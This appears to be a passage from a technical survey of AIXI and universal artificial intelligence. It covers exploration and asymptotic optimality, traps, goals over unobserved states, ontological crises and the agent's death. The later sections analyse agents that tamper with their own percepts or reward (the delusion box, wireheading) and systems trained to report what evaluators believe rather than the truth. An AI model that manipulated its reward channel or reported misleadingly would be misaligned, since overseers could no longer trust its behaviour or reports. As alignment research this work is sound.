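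This position is consistent, but if any computable policy is almost maximally intelligent on some machine, calling an agent intelligent means little until someone has defended the choice of machine. Meulemans and colleagues likewise cite the dogmatic prior as a notable case in which AIXI never converges to optimal behaviour. Adding exploration can make the agent less dependent on the prior, but it then no longer maximises V_ξ, and the case for it rests on its long-run performance.

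*From AGI to ASI* says that no agent achieves a higher expected reward than AIXI under the universal prior, and calls this the "precise sense in which AIXI is optimal". It adds that AIXI doesn't get the highest reward in every environment. This is correct. Its use of AIXI as the upper limit of its intelligence scale is also correct, as long as AIXI and the scale use the same universal machine.

*From AGI to ASI* is less convincing on exploration and on the choice of machine. It says that AIXI implicitly solves the problem of when to explore, because useful exploration raises expected reward, and that AIXI stops exploring once it is sufficiently certain. Under a dogmatic prior, AIXI may be certain enough never to start. The paper also reports the common view that the choice of machine is irrelevant in the limit, since any universal machine can imitate any other with a program of fixed length.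 That argument works for prediction but not for AIXI's actions, since the dogmatic machine also needs only a short program to imitate the original. *From AGI to ASI* acknowledges that the choice may matter in practice, and suggests training approximate versions of AIXI on as much data from interesting sources as possible. This would in effect replace the universal prior with one fitted to the world that produced the data.

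## Can an agent catch up with one that knew the environment from the start?

AIXI's early choices depend on its prior, but with enough time it might make up for poor ones. We can test this by comparing AIXI with an informed agent that knows the true environment μ and follows the best policy for it. In some classes of environments, AIXI's average reward approaches that of the informed agent. No agent can guarantee this in the class of all computable environments, because a single wrong action may permanently reduce the reward it can obtain.

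### Self-optimising policies

Suppose the agent acts for m cycles and all its rewards count equally. A policy, which may depend on m, is self-optimising for a class of environments if its average reward per cycle approaches the best possible average in each environment as m grows. In 2002 Hutter proved that if some policy is self-optimising for a class, then so is the policy π_ξ that maximises V_ξ, as long as ξ gives every environment in the class a positive weight.

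The proof needs only the linearity of value. Let π′ be a self-optimising policy, and let V stand for average reward over the lifetime. Then

w_μ (V_μ^∗ − V_μ^(π_ξ)) ≤ Σ w_ν (V_ν^∗ − V_ν^(π_ξ)) ≤ Σ w_ν (V_ν^∗ − V_ν^(π′)).

The first inequality holds because the left side is one term of a sum of nonnegative terms. The second holds because π_ξ is balanced Pareto optimal. As m grows, the right side tends to zero, since finitely many environments hold almost all the weight and the shortfall of π′ vanishes in each of them. Dividing by w_μ gives the theorem. For example, if π′ is within 0.001 of the best average in every environment and w_μ is 0.05, then π_ξ is within 0.02 of the best average in μ.

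In the example of the machine with the doubtful left lever, "try left once" is self-optimising for the two possible environments because its expected loss over its whole life is at most half a coin. By the theorem, the Bayes-optimal policy must also try the left lever if the lifetime is long enough. Trying it gains 0.5m coins with probability 0.05 and loses half a coin with probability 0.95, so it is worthwhile if m is greater than 19. With γ = 0.9, the whole future counts only as much as ten undiscounted cycles, which is why the agent never tried the left lever.

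Hutter proves a similar theorem for discounted rewards. With weights of 1/k², the future becomes more and more important relative to the present, and the agent on this machine tries the left lever in cycle 37.

His main example is the class of ergodic Markov decision processes, in which some policy visits every state infinitely often with probability 1. A simple learner acts at random for about m^(2/3) of its m cycles, counts how often each action in each state led to each result, and then follows the best policy for the estimated probabilities. If m is a million, the random phase takes 10,000 cycles, or one per cent. The estimation error is about 1/√10,000, also one per cent, up to a factor that depends on the process. So the learner is self-optimising, and by the theorem the Bayes-optimal policy for any countable class of such processes is too, even though it has no built-in random phase.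 The discounted version requires γ_(k+1)/γ_k to approach 1, which is true of the weights 1/k² but not of 0.9^k.

### A first action that cannot be undone

Suppose two environments each have two levers. In the first, pulling the left lever in cycle 1 brings a coin in every cycle from then on, and pulling the right lever instead means no coin ever comes. In the second, the effects of the levers are swapped.

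An agent that knows which of the two environments it is in gets the full value of 1. A policy that pulls the left lever first with probability p has value p in one environment and 1 − p in the other, so it falls short by at least 1/2 in at least one of them, however long it runs. The same bound holds if the decisive pull comes in a later cycle, provided all earlier percepts are the same in both environments.

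Both environments are computable, so they belong to AIXI's class M. Therefore no policy is self-optimising for M, and Hutter's theorem gives no guarantee for AIXI in this class. The agent that pulled the wrong lever is in a trap, a situation it cannot leave and where it can attain less reward than before. Ergodic processes have no traps, so random exploration was harmless in them.

### Comparing agents from the history they have reached

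Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, proposed a standard that some agents can meet. A policy π is strongly asymptotically optimal for a class if, for every μ in the class,

V_μ^∗(h_t) − V_μ^π(h_t) → 0 with probability 1 under μ^π.

The informed agent now takes over after a history that π has produced, so any damage π has done affects it too. In the two environments above, after a wrong first pull, the agent gets nothing in any later cycle, and an informed agent that took over would also get nothing. The gap is zero from cycle 2 onwards, so every policy meets the standard.

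Weak asymptotic optimality requires only that the average of these gaps over cycles 1 to t tend to zero. Suppose the right lever gives a reward half the time, the left lever never does, and an agent pulls left in cycles 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. With γ = 0.9, each left pull lowers the value by 0.05, so the gap does not tend to zero and the agent fails the strong standard. But it pulls left only 20 times in the first million cycles, which makes its average gap about 0.00001. That average tends to zero, so the agent meets the weak standard.

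Hutter's discounted theorem also compares values from a given history, and Leike reports that it has caused great confusion about where the history comes from. In Leike's formulation, a policy π produces the history by acting in μ. If other policies approach the best value in every environment of the class along that history, then the Bayes-optimal policy also approaches the best value in μ along it. AIXI can thus learn enough from a history in which another policy explored, but it may not produce such a history itself.

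### Why AIXI stops exploring

Hutter conjectured that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal. In 2010 Laurent Orseau proved that it is not, because AIXI eventually stops exploring in some environments.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example with a small class of environments and γ = 0.9. One action always brings reward 1/2. The other brings nothing before cycle i and reward 1 from then on, and the agent doesn't know i. It gives probability 1/2 to the second action never bringing reward and 1/(2(i+1)(i+2)) to each starting cycle i = 0, 1, 2, …. In cycle 0, trying the second action once is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for ignoring it. But if the agent tries it in cycle 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will ever bring reward falls to 1/103. Another try is then worth at most about 0.455,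 which is less than 0.5, so the agent never tries again, even if the action starts to bring reward in cycle 200.

Orseau's theorem shows that something similar happens under every prior that gives all computable environments positive weight. As Leike presents it, the proof uses a deterministic environment μ. Pulling the right lever always gives reward 1/2. Pulling the left lever in cycle t starts a stretch with no reward, long enough that only 1/t of the discount weight remaining at cycle t is left when it ends.

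Suppose AIXI pulled left infinitely often. The true value of its policy at those moments would be at most 1/t, which tends to zero. AIXI learns the value of its own policy, so its estimate V_ξ^∗ would also tend to zero at those moments. But the weight of μ never falls below w_μ, because μ predicts every percept with certainty, and in μ the agent could get 1/2 by pulling right. V_ξ^∗ is therefore never below w_μ/2. This is a contradiction, so AIXI never pulls left after some cycle t_0.

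Another environment agrees with μ up to t_0, but its left lever brings reward 1 in every later cycle. AIXI receives the same percepts as in μ, so it keeps pulling right and gets 1/2 when it could get 1. The gap is 1/2 in every later cycle, so its average tends to 1/2 as well.

A better choice of weights would avoid the dogmatic prior, but no choice of positive weights avoids Orseau's theorem.

### What no deterministic policy can do

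Lattimore and Hutter found that if the discount is computable, no deterministic policy, Bayesian or not, is strongly asymptotically optimal for the class of all deterministic computable environments.

Suppose γ is 0.9, "up" always gives a reward of 1/2, and "down" gives nothing. A strongly optimal policy can't choose "down" three times in a row infinitely often, because each such run loses more than a quarter of the value available at its start. So after some cycle T it never does. A second environment is the same up to T, but after that the third "down" in a row and every later "down" give a reward of 1. The policy never discovers this, so its value stays at or below 0.5, while always choosing "down" is worth 0.9² = 0.81. For other computable discounts the length of the run changes, but the gap is always at least 1/4.

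The argument depends on predicting exactly what the policy will do. Leike stresses that it does not cover policies that choose some actions at random.

No computable deterministic policy meets the weak standard, because a computable environment can calculate the policy's next action and reward every action except that one. For some far-sighted discounts, such as γ_k = 1/(k(k+1)), no deterministic policy meets it, computable or not. Under this discount, half of the remaining weight at cycle t lies beyond cycle 2t. An environment can require t exploratory actions in a row before giving a large reward, and an agent that keeps making such long attempts spends a fixed share of its time on them. Growing horizons helped in ergodic Markov decision processes because a fixed amount of exploration was enough, so the reward lost to it became negligible. In the class of all computable environments, the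 exploration required can grow with the horizon.

### Adding exploration

An agent can avoid Orseau's result by exploring more than its expected reward justifies, but whether this works depends on when it explores. Suppose it acts at random with probability 1/t in cycle t, and can discover something important about the environment only by exploring in cycles 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. It explores in those cycles with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, so with probability 0.29 it explores in none of them.

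Tor Lattimore's BayesExp combines AIXI with an agent that seeks information instead of reward. The information gain from exploring is the relative entropy between the environments' weights afterward and their weights beforehand. If the best exploratory policy has an expected gain above a threshold ε_t, BayesExp follows that policy for a whole effective horizon, the number of cycles that carry all but a small part of the remaining discount weight. Otherwise it acts like AIXI for one cycle. The threshold slowly falls to zero.

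On the machine with the doubtful left lever, one left pull reveals the true environment, for an expected information gain of about 0.29 bits. BayesExp makes that pull once its threshold falls below this gain, whatever the expected reward. If the prior has finite entropy, the agent can gain only a finite amount of information, so it explores less and less often. If the horizon doesn't grow too fast, BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal, which means that the average gap tends to zero with probability 1.

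Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933 for choosing between treatments, draws one environment at random according to the current weights. The agent follows that environment's best policy for an effective horizon and then draws again. In the lever example, each draw has a 5 per cent chance of picking the environment in which the left lever pays, so the agent pulls that lever within 100 draws with probability 0.994. More generally, the weight of the true environment does not tend to zero, so the agent keeps drawing it and acting on it. An environment that wrongly predicts more reward loses its weight once the agent has acted on it and not received that reward.

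Leike proves that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean, meaning that the gap in cycle t, averaged over all possible histories, tends to zero. A single history may still contain infinitely many experiments that reduce reward. Asymptotic optimality in mean neither implies weak asymptotic optimality nor follows from it. For example, the agent that pulled left in cycles 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on is weakly asymptotically optimal but not asymptotically optimal in mean, because its gap in those cycles never shrinks.

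For some years it was unknown whether any policy could be strongly asymptotically optimal for all computable stochastic environments. Cohen, Catt and Hutter found one that works if the agent's horizon is bounded (*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, 2019). Their agent, Inq, explores at random, with a probability that rises with the information it expects to gain from explorations of various lengths.

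### AIQI: learning values without a model

All these agents keep weights for possible environments. Kim and Lee's model-free agent, AIQI, instead uses a Bayesian mixture of rules for predicting its return, the discounted sum of its next H rewards. It predicts the return for each action it could take now and takes the action with the highest prediction, except that with a small fixed probability τ it picks an action at random.

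The agent learns the return of a cycle only after H cycles, so AIQI uses N predictors in rotation, with N at least H. Each predictor has a copy of the history with a return inserted at every N-th cycle, so by the time the predictor's turn comes again, the previous return is complete.

The proof requires the mixture to give positive weight to the true distribution of AIQI's own returns, a condition called a grain of truth. This is hard to satisfy because those returns depend on AIQI's future actions, and hence on the predictor itself. Kim and Lee satisfy it with reflective oracles, idealised devices that answer questions about programs that can themselves query the oracle.

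Under this condition AIQI is strongly asymptotically ε-optimal. This means that for any ε above zero, AIQI's settings can be chosen so that, with probability 1, the gap to the best value eventually stays at most negligibly above ε. For ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, it is enough to explore in one cycle out of a thousand, predict returns over 66 cycles, rounded down to the nearest thousandth, and use 104 predictors. The gap may not vanish, because AIQI never stops exploring. This constant exploration gives every short sequence of actions a fixed minimum probability, so the predictions become accurate even for actions AIQI usually avoids. The same proof works for a version of Self-AIXI, an agent that also predicts its own actions, if it explores in this way.

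Unlike AIXI, AIQI can fail to learn to act well from a history that another policy produced. A simplified version of Kim and Lee's counterexample has rounds of two pulls, with a reward at the end of each round. Pulling left twice brings 1, left then right brings 0, and any round that starts with a right pull brings 0.3. The policy that produces the history starts with either lever equally often, but after a left pull it pulls left again only 15 per cent of the time. AIQI correctly learns that rounds starting with a left pull bring 0.15 on average under that policy, so it prefers to start with the right lever. AIXI learns what each pair of pulls brings, so it chooses left twice.

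### Exploring into a trap

An agent that walks into a trap satisfies all of these standards from then on. Lattimore and Hutter noted this when they defined the standards, and considered it an apparently unavoidable problem for learning in environments with traps. Leike and Hutter add that BayesExp must take exploratory actions that it estimates are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. *AIXIjs* (2017), which describes a software demonstration of such agents, advises taking asymptotic optimality "with a grain of salt".

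Cohen and colleagues proved a formal version of this objection. They assume that the true environment doesn't offer almost maximal reward forever, and that the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal for all computable environments. Then, with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if there is no recognisable situation that keeps recurring and in which some fixed plan would have at least a fixed chance of causing the event. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would normally be able to destroy itself.

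The proof shows that such an agent must try every plan infinitely often if it has endless opportunities to do so. Suppose it tries some plan only finitely often. Some computable environment behaves exactly like the true one until the agent tries the plan again, and then gives reward 1 forever. The agent never does, so it misses this reward and is not asymptotically optimal in that environment. The requirement applies to dangerous plans too. If a plan destroys the agent with probability 0.001 each time, the chance of surviving 10,000 attempts is about 0.00005.

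A slightly weaker theorem holds for weakly optimal agents, and Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq try everything even without the assumption about maximal reward. AIQI's guarantee differs from the one in the theorem, but its constant exploration has the same effect. With τ = 0.001 and two levers, it pulls each lever with probability at least 0.0005 in every cycle. If one lever is always fatal, AIQI survives at most 2,000 cycles on average.

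The objection rules out asymptotic optimality as a measure of success, because the standard measures only whether an agent has learned to act well in its present position, not what it gave up to get there. Cohen and colleagues therefore call it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring when the risk seems too high. But the same caution can keep AIXI from ever pulling a harmless lever that always gives a reward.

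The objection is much weaker when the environment always lets the agent recover from its mistakes. Leike shows that Thompson sampling then has sublinear regret. Regret is the total reward by which the agent falls short of one that knew the environment from the start. "Sublinear" means that this shortfall, divided by the number of cycles, tends to zero, so the agent catches up in average reward.

For environments with traps, Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a human. When Mentee expects to gain enough information, it lets the mentor choose the action, and otherwise it maximises expected reward. If its horizon is bounded and its prior includes the mentor's policy, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor in the limit, and the probability that it defers tends to zero. In a simulated environment with traps, it did better than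 both a weak mentor and the asymptotically optimal agents. The guarantee compares Mentee with the mentor, not with an agent that knew the environment from the start, and Mentee's safety depends on the mentor not exploring recklessly. The mentor doesn't have to recognise every danger, because some disastrous sequences of actions are so complicated and unfamiliar that a mentor would never try them.

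## Can the agent value something it never perceives?

The standards in the last two sections all measure reward, which is part of the percept. But people usually want an agent to achieve something in the world, such as keeping a diamond safe. Suppose an agent guards a vault and can see inside only through a camera. In one world, the diamond is in the vault. In another, a thief has replaced it with a picture that looks the same on camera, and no action the agent can take reveals the difference.

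Whatever the agent does, the camera shows a diamond in both worlds. They are therefore behaviourally equivalent, which makes them a single environment ν with a single prior weight. Let u be a utility function that assigns a number to each complete history h. The expected utility of a policy π is

V_(ν,u)^π = Σ ν^π(h) · u(h),

and every term in this sum is the same for both worlds. No choice of u can make the agent prefer the one with the diamond.

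Changing the goal can't make the agent act differently in the two worlds either, because a policy depends only on the history. The goal matters when the agent's actions affect the diamond without affecting the camera. Suppose the agent has to press one of two buttons in the vault in cycle 1. One button bolts the door and the other lets the thief in, but the camera shows a diamond either way. Designers who know that the left button bolts the door can give utility 1 to all histories that begin with a left press. If they don't know which button bolts the door, the agent can't find out for them, because "left bolts the door" and "right bolts the door" are also the same environment.

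### Utility over histories

In 2011 Daniel Dewey proposed replacing AIXI's reward with a utility function over the history of interaction. Such a function can describe any agent. For a deterministic agent, the utility can be defined as 1 if every action in the history is the one that agent would have taken, and 0 otherwise. Maximising this utility reproduces the agent's behaviour exactly. Utility functions let designers specify goals that no reward signal expresses, but only in terms of actions and percepts.

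When histories are infinite, there may be no best policy. Suppose the utility is 1 − 1/t if the agent first pulls a lever in cycle t, and 0 if it never does. Pulling the lever one cycle later is always better, but an agent that keeps waiting gets 0. Wyeth and Hutter exclude such cases by requiring utility to be continuous, so that as two histories agree for longer and longer, their utilities approach each other. The lever's utility is not continuous, because waiting for a million cycles and then pulling has utility close to 1, while waiting forever has utility 0.

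Every continuous utility function has an optimal policy under AIXI's mixture. Discounted reward is continuous, and so is a goal that concerns only the percept in cycle 100, which needs no discount. Wyeth and Hutter also prove that if a program can approximate the utility from below, and the agent treats missing probability as if the worst continuation of the history followed, then a program can approximate the best achievable value from below too. Although these results add generality, the utilities are still functions of actions and percepts, so they can depend on what the camera shows but not on the diamond itself.

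### The delusion box

An agent that values what its camera shows may prefer hanging a picture in front of the camera to changing the scene. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, model this shortcut as a delusion box, which sits between the agent and an inner environment. Each action combines an ordinary action for the inner environment with a small program that the box applies to the resulting observation before the agent receives it. The agent can therefore make itself observe anything it likes.

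Suppose a reward-maximising agent assigns probability P to the box's existence and expects an average reward of r̄ without using it. If the box exists, the agent can use it to set its reward to 1 in every cycle, so using the box gives an expected reward of at least P per cycle. Not using it gives at most P · r̄ + (1 − P). The agent therefore uses the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), if not earlier. This threshold is about 0.67 for r̄ = 0.5 and about 0.91 for r̄ = 0.9. The argument assumes that the agent has already explored enough to be this confident. Since AIXI can stop exploring, it may never discover a box that exists.

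A goal-seeking agent gets utility once, when its observations satisfy some condition, and the utility halves with each cycle of delay. If honest work takes ten cycles and the box can produce the right observations in three, the agent uses the box when P exceeds 2^−7, or 1/128. A prediction-seeking agent gets utility for each correct prediction, so it programs the box to output something easy to predict. Both agents replace their observations and so stop observing the world. The reward-maximising agent needs to overwrite only the reward and can still observe everything else.

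The exception is the knowledge-seeking agent, which gains utility by ruling out possible environments. It learns nothing about the inner environment from observations it has written itself, so it has a reason to leave the box alone. Ring and Orseau argue this for a version of the agent that knows the true environment, and they claim only that it won't use the box consistently. They expect the learning version to behave similarly. They present all four results as statements with supporting arguments, not as theorems.

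AIXI treats the box and the inner environment as a single environment in which certain actions bring high reward. The function ν does not distinguish the world from a device that falsifies the agent's percepts. Since histories include actions, designers could give utility 0 to every history in which the agent tampers with its percepts. In *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* (2012), Alex Mennen objects that this prohibition would have to be perfect, because the agent would exploit any gap in it. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Everitt and Hutter avoid having to list forbidden actions. Their agent treats reward as evidence about its utility function, and a constraint defined by the agent's own beliefs removes the incentive to tamper with the reward signal.

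### Utility over the agent's model

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, starts from how people think about things they can't see. His dogs are out of sight as he writes, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he cares about their happiness, not about his observations of them. He therefore defines utility on the model of the world that the agent learns. The agent first finds the program q that best explains its history, taking into account both the program's length and how well it predicts. It then looks in the program's variables for whatever the designers described, such as "the diamond". Let z be a history of the program's internal states. The utility is

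u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z),

which averages over the hidden states the program may have gone through.

In Hibbard's main example, the world has three hidden variables, each true or false. The agent can see two of them and can overwrite what it sees. Its goal is to set one of its outputs equal to the third variable. The world usually runs through a fixed cycle of seven states, but each step has a 1 per cent chance of an error that only observation can reveal. If the agent overwrote its observations, it would lose track of the cycle and guess the third variable less accurately, so it doesn't overwrite them. In a second example, an agent that watches the world gets a long-run utility of 0.875 per cycle, compared with 0.5 for one that blinds itself.

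These examples show that a model-based goal can give an agent a reason to keep its percepts accurate. Hibbard notes that this reason disappears once the agent has learned a deterministic world, because further observation adds nothing. The examples are easier than the vault case. In the first, the third variable always equals the value one visible variable had a cycle earlier and the value the other will have a cycle later, so its value is hidden only when the agent has to match it.

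The formula also sums over z, so u(h) is again a function of the history. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* points out that it has to be a function of the entire history, because the agent infers the model from all of it. Designers can now describe the diamond itself instead of working out which histories indicate one, because the agent's model connects the diamond to percepts.

That connection can be ambiguous, because programs with the same outputs may contain different objects. For the vault, the shortest program might print the camera image in every cycle and contain neither a diamond nor a picture, so the designers' description would match nothing. In other cases, the description might match several things. Hibbard accepts that the agent then fails or has to keep searching, and says that his approach needs valid assumptions about the environment. More observations of the diamond would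 help. If the agent had watched people carry it around and lock it away, the shortest program for all those percepts might well simulate a diamond that stays where people put it.

Mennen keeps AIXI's sum over programs q instead of selecting a single program, but replaces the rewards with a utility U(q, a), where a is the sequence of actions. U has to compute everything that happens when q receives those actions, and then score how desirable it is. He concludes that such an agent would not tamper with its percepts for their own sake. But the designers must supply a U that identifies diamonds in every possible program, including programs that describe the world in terms nobody has thought of.

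Suppose a 200-bit program simulates a vault in which the left button bolts the door, and a 203-bit program simulates one in which the right button does. Let U be 1 if the diamond stays and 0 if the thief takes it. If these are the only two programs, their relative weights are 8/9 and 1/9, so pressing left has an expected utility of about 0.89 and pressing right about 0.11. The agent therefore clearly prefers the left button, a preference that a reward based on the camera could not give it.

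This preference comes entirely from the prior, because both programs predict the same percepts. On a universal machine that made the second program four bits shorter, the agent would press right. Whether the mixture was a sum over programs or over environments made little difference for rewards, but it matters here because a sum over environments merges the two programs into one term and loses the information that U depends on.

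### When the model's vocabulary changes

A goal defined on a model can also lose its meaning when the agent adopts a better model. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things that exist according to a model. Suppose an agent trained in classical physics aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the motion of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, the goal may no longer refer to anything. AIXI never has such a crisis, because the set of possible percepts stays the same whatever it learns. De Blanc still finds this solution unsatisfactory, since reward is only a proxy for the changes that designers care about.

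His alternative is to translate the new model's states into the old ones. Both models have finitely many hidden states. A map φ sends each new state to a probability distribution over old states, and a second map goes the other way. He chooses the pair of maps that makes the models match each other as closely as possible, both in how actions change the state and in what the agent observes. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states, weighted by the probabilities φ gives them.

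De Blanc tests this on an agent that wants to stand at the right end of a corridor. The agent sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It first believes the corridor has four positions, then learns there are five. The best maps from ten runs of a search program match each end to the same end in the new model and split the new middle position almost equally between the two old inner positions. This gives the right end utility 1 and every other position utility 0, as one would hope. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models.

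The vault is a harder test. Suppose the old model has two states, "diamond" and "picture", which never change and look the same on camera. If the new model also has two such states, swapping them gives a translation as good as the correct one, because the method deliberately ignores labels and nothing else distinguishes the states. If the new model has only one state, the best φ assigns it half to "diamond" and half to "picture". The state's utility is then 1/2 whatever the agent does, so the goal no longer affects the agent's actions. A thief who can turn "diamond" into "picture" but not the reverse would break the symmetry between two-state models, but only if the new model also includes the thief.

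*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) considers two agents that agree on the probabilities of two sets of observations, where each agent explains the connection between the two sets with its own hidden variables. The first agent can be sure that its variable is a function of the second agent's variables exactly when the two sets are independent given the first agent's variable and each set alone determines that variable.

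A coin's bias approximately meets both conditions for two batches of 1,000 tosses, since either batch gives a good estimate of it. An agent that models the tosses as draws from a Pólya urn should therefore have something close to the bias in its model, and the proportion of black balls after the first batch is close to it. The diamond fails the second condition, because no amount of camera footage determines whether it is there. Another model could predict the footage perfectly and contain nothing that corresponds to the diamond.

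### Do percepts suffice after all?

A defender of AIXI's definition can reply that any difference worth caring about eventually affects what the agent perceives. Neptune was too faint to see with the naked eye, but it disturbed the orbit of Uranus, and astronomers worked out its position before Johann Galle observed it in 1846. *Ontic state recovery through prediction* (2026) takes a similar view when it defines a system's state as its complete set of responses to a range of possible queries, so two configurations that respond identically to every query are the same state.

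The reply works if somebody will open the vault in cycle 100 and let the agent see a jeweller's report. The two worlds are then different environments, and a utility function over histories can assign higher value to histories in which the jeweller finds a diamond. The goal should not be a discounted reward, though, because with γ = 0.9 cycle 100 has only about three millionths of the total weight. The agent must also be unable to forge the report, since a delusion box could produce that percept too.

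If nobody ever opens the vault, a defender of the reply has to deny that the difference matters. This position is consistent but harder to defend if the owner opens the vault after the agent's last cycle, because the owner then perceives a difference that the agent never does. Whether a fact is observable depends on the observer, and ν describes only what one agent can observe.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) studies the opposite case, in which an AI system may know things that its developers can't observe. A system that watched the theft could know the diamond is gone while its developers see only the camera image. The developers want to train the system to report honestly what it believes, but they can reward only answers that look correct to them. An honest system and one that reports what its evaluators would believe get the same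 rewards as long as the evaluators are right.

Friedl and colleagues prove that even perfect feedback during training can produce the second kind of system, if the evaluators would make mistakes in some situation outside training and the training method doesn't distinguish between equally capable systems. Their proof assumes that the developers and the system describe the world with the same variables. They leave open what an honest answer would be if the system's model contained nothing corresponding to the diamond.

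## Can the agent represent its own death?

An agent never perceives its own death, but death differs from the theft that the vault's camera cannot show, because no percepts come after death. AIXI's class M includes environments with missing probability, in which percepts can stop. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies.

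### Death as the end of percepts

After a history h_(t−1) and an action a_t, the chance of death under an environment ν is the semimeasure loss, expressed as a share of the probability of reaching that point:

L_ν(h_(t−1) a_t) = 1 − Σ ν(e_t | h_(t−1) a_t)

The sum runs over all possible percepts. A policy chooses each new action after a percept, so an agent that receives no percept never acts again. For any sequence of death probabilities, some environment has exactly those probabilities as its losses. On the defective lever machine, for example, the loss is 0.25 when the agent pulls left again after a left pull has paid.

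Death could instead be a condition that the agent enters and cannot leave. Martin and colleagues describe this without using states by adding a death percept to the environment and giving it the missing probability, so that the probabilities sum to 1. Once this percept appears, it repeats in every later cycle, whatever the agent does. If it carries reward 0, every policy has the same value as before, because the new terms in the average are all zero.

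On the defective machine, for example, "always left" earns an average of 0.6 coins in cycle 1 and 0.09 + 0.32 = 0.41 in cycle 2, so its value is the mean of the two, 0.505. Adding a death percept with probability 0.15 and reward 0 in cycle 2 would not change this value, because it contributes 0.15 × 0 = 0. AIXI therefore behaves as if death meant reward 0 forever, even though nobody has specified a reward for death.

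This equivalence requires the agent to get credit for rewards it earned before dying. Hutter's original definition of value for infinite lifetimes doesn't give this credit. It adds up the rewards in each history of m cycles, weights the totals by the histories' probabilities, and lets m grow, so it excludes histories that end early and the rewards in them. In an example from Leike and Hutter, one action brings reward 1 and then the environment ends, while another brings a tiny reward and then zero reward forever. Under the original definition, the agent takes the tiny reward. Applied to two cycles of the defective machine, the same rule lowers the value of "always left" from 0.505 to 0.43.

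Leike and Hutter use a recursive definition that counts each reward when it arrives. Their main reason is computability. If rewards are non-negative, including more cycles never lowers the sum, and for any chosen distance, a program can produce guesses that converge to a policy within that distance of the best one. For some universal machines, no program can do this under the original definition with an infinite horizon. Martin and colleagues also use the recursive value.

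### When adding a constant changes the decision

Wyeth and Hutter illustrate the cost of dying with an environment that has two actions. The safe action always pays 1. The risky action pays 2 with probability 1/2, and otherwise the interaction ends without another percept. Cycle t has the discount weight 2^−t, and these weights add up to 1. The values of always choosing the same action are

V(safe) = Σ 2^−t · 1 = 1

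V(risky) = Σ 2^−t · 2^−t · 2 = 2/3.

In the second sum, one factor 2^−t is the discount and the other is the probability that the agent is still receiving percepts in cycle t. A risky action has an expected reward of 2 × 1/2 = 1 in its own cycle, the same as the safe action, so the difference in value comes entirely from the later rewards that the agent may lose.

Adding a constant c to every reward normally adds c to the value of every policy, so it changes no decision. But a dead agent doesn't receive the constant, so the value of a policy becomes V + c · S, where S is the expected share of the discount weight in cycles the agent survives. S is 1 for the safe action and 1/3 for the risky one. If c is −3, the reward is −2 for the safe action and −1 for the risky one, and their values are −2 and 2/3 − 3 × 1/3 = −1/3. The agent now prefers the risky action because death ends the negative rewards.

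Martin and colleagues prove two results about an agent that knows its environment. If rewards are non-negative and some action has positive value, the agent never takes an action that leads to certain immediate death, since that action has value 0. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available, since every alternative has negative value.

Non-negative rewards are not enough to make an agent cautious, however. In Wyeth and Hutter's environment, the agent would choose the risky action if the reward for it were more than 3. Subtracting 1 from the original rewards would have the same effect, because safety would then give a reward of 0, the same value as death, while surviving the risk would give 1.

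Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards might be a safeguard. An agent that preferred death would destroy itself once it was competent enough, instead of improving itself until it threatened people. They acknowledge that such an agent would be dangerous too, and that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself is a hard design problem. The safeguard relies on the agent expecting its destruction to end its percepts, because an agent that expected negative rewards to continue afterwards would have no such reason to destroy itself.

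### What survival teaches the agent

AIXI has no access to its true risk of death, so its estimate is the semimeasure loss of its mixture, L_ξ. If the true environment μ is computable and has no missing probability, the bound on prediction errors implies that this estimate tends to zero along the agent's path. Martin and colleagues show that it also tends to zero in computable environments where the agent can die.

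Their proof compares μ with μ_norm, a version of μ rescaled so that no probability is missing and the agent can't die. Each time a percept arrives, the weight of μ relative to μ_norm is multiplied by 1 − L_μ, so it can fall but never rise. With a 10 per cent risk of death in every cycle, it falls to about half a per cent of its starting value after fifty cycles.

Since μ is computable, μ_norm is too, and it has positive weight in AIXI's mixture. On histories that continue, the mixture's predictions therefore converge to those of μ_norm. If μ_norm has weight 2^−100, the sum of AIXI's risk estimates over all time is at most 69.3 on average, so the estimate is 1 per cent or more in at most about 6,900 cycles on average. These averages use the probabilities of μ_norm, so they describe agents that survive. In an environment with a 10 per cent risk of death in every cycle, the chance of surviving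 forever is zero, so the convergence describes what an agent comes to believe if it happens to keep surviving.

The cause is an observation selection effect. Only the agent's death could count as evidence for μ over μ_norm, and the agent cannot learn from it. An outside observer who watched a thousand such agents for one cycle would see about a hundred of them die, but each agent sees only its own survival. The agent's reasoning is still consistent with Bayes' rule. Someone who has survived fifty rounds of Russian roulette has good reason to suspect that the gun isn't loaded, but if it is loaded, this reasoning misleads everyone who survives that long.

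Suppose an agent in Wyeth and Hutter's environment isn't sure whether the risky action is dangerous, and assigns probability p to an alternative in which that action always gives a reward of 2 and never ends the interaction. Always choosing the risky action then has an expected value of 2p + (2/3)(1 − p), which exceeds 1 when p is greater than 1/4.

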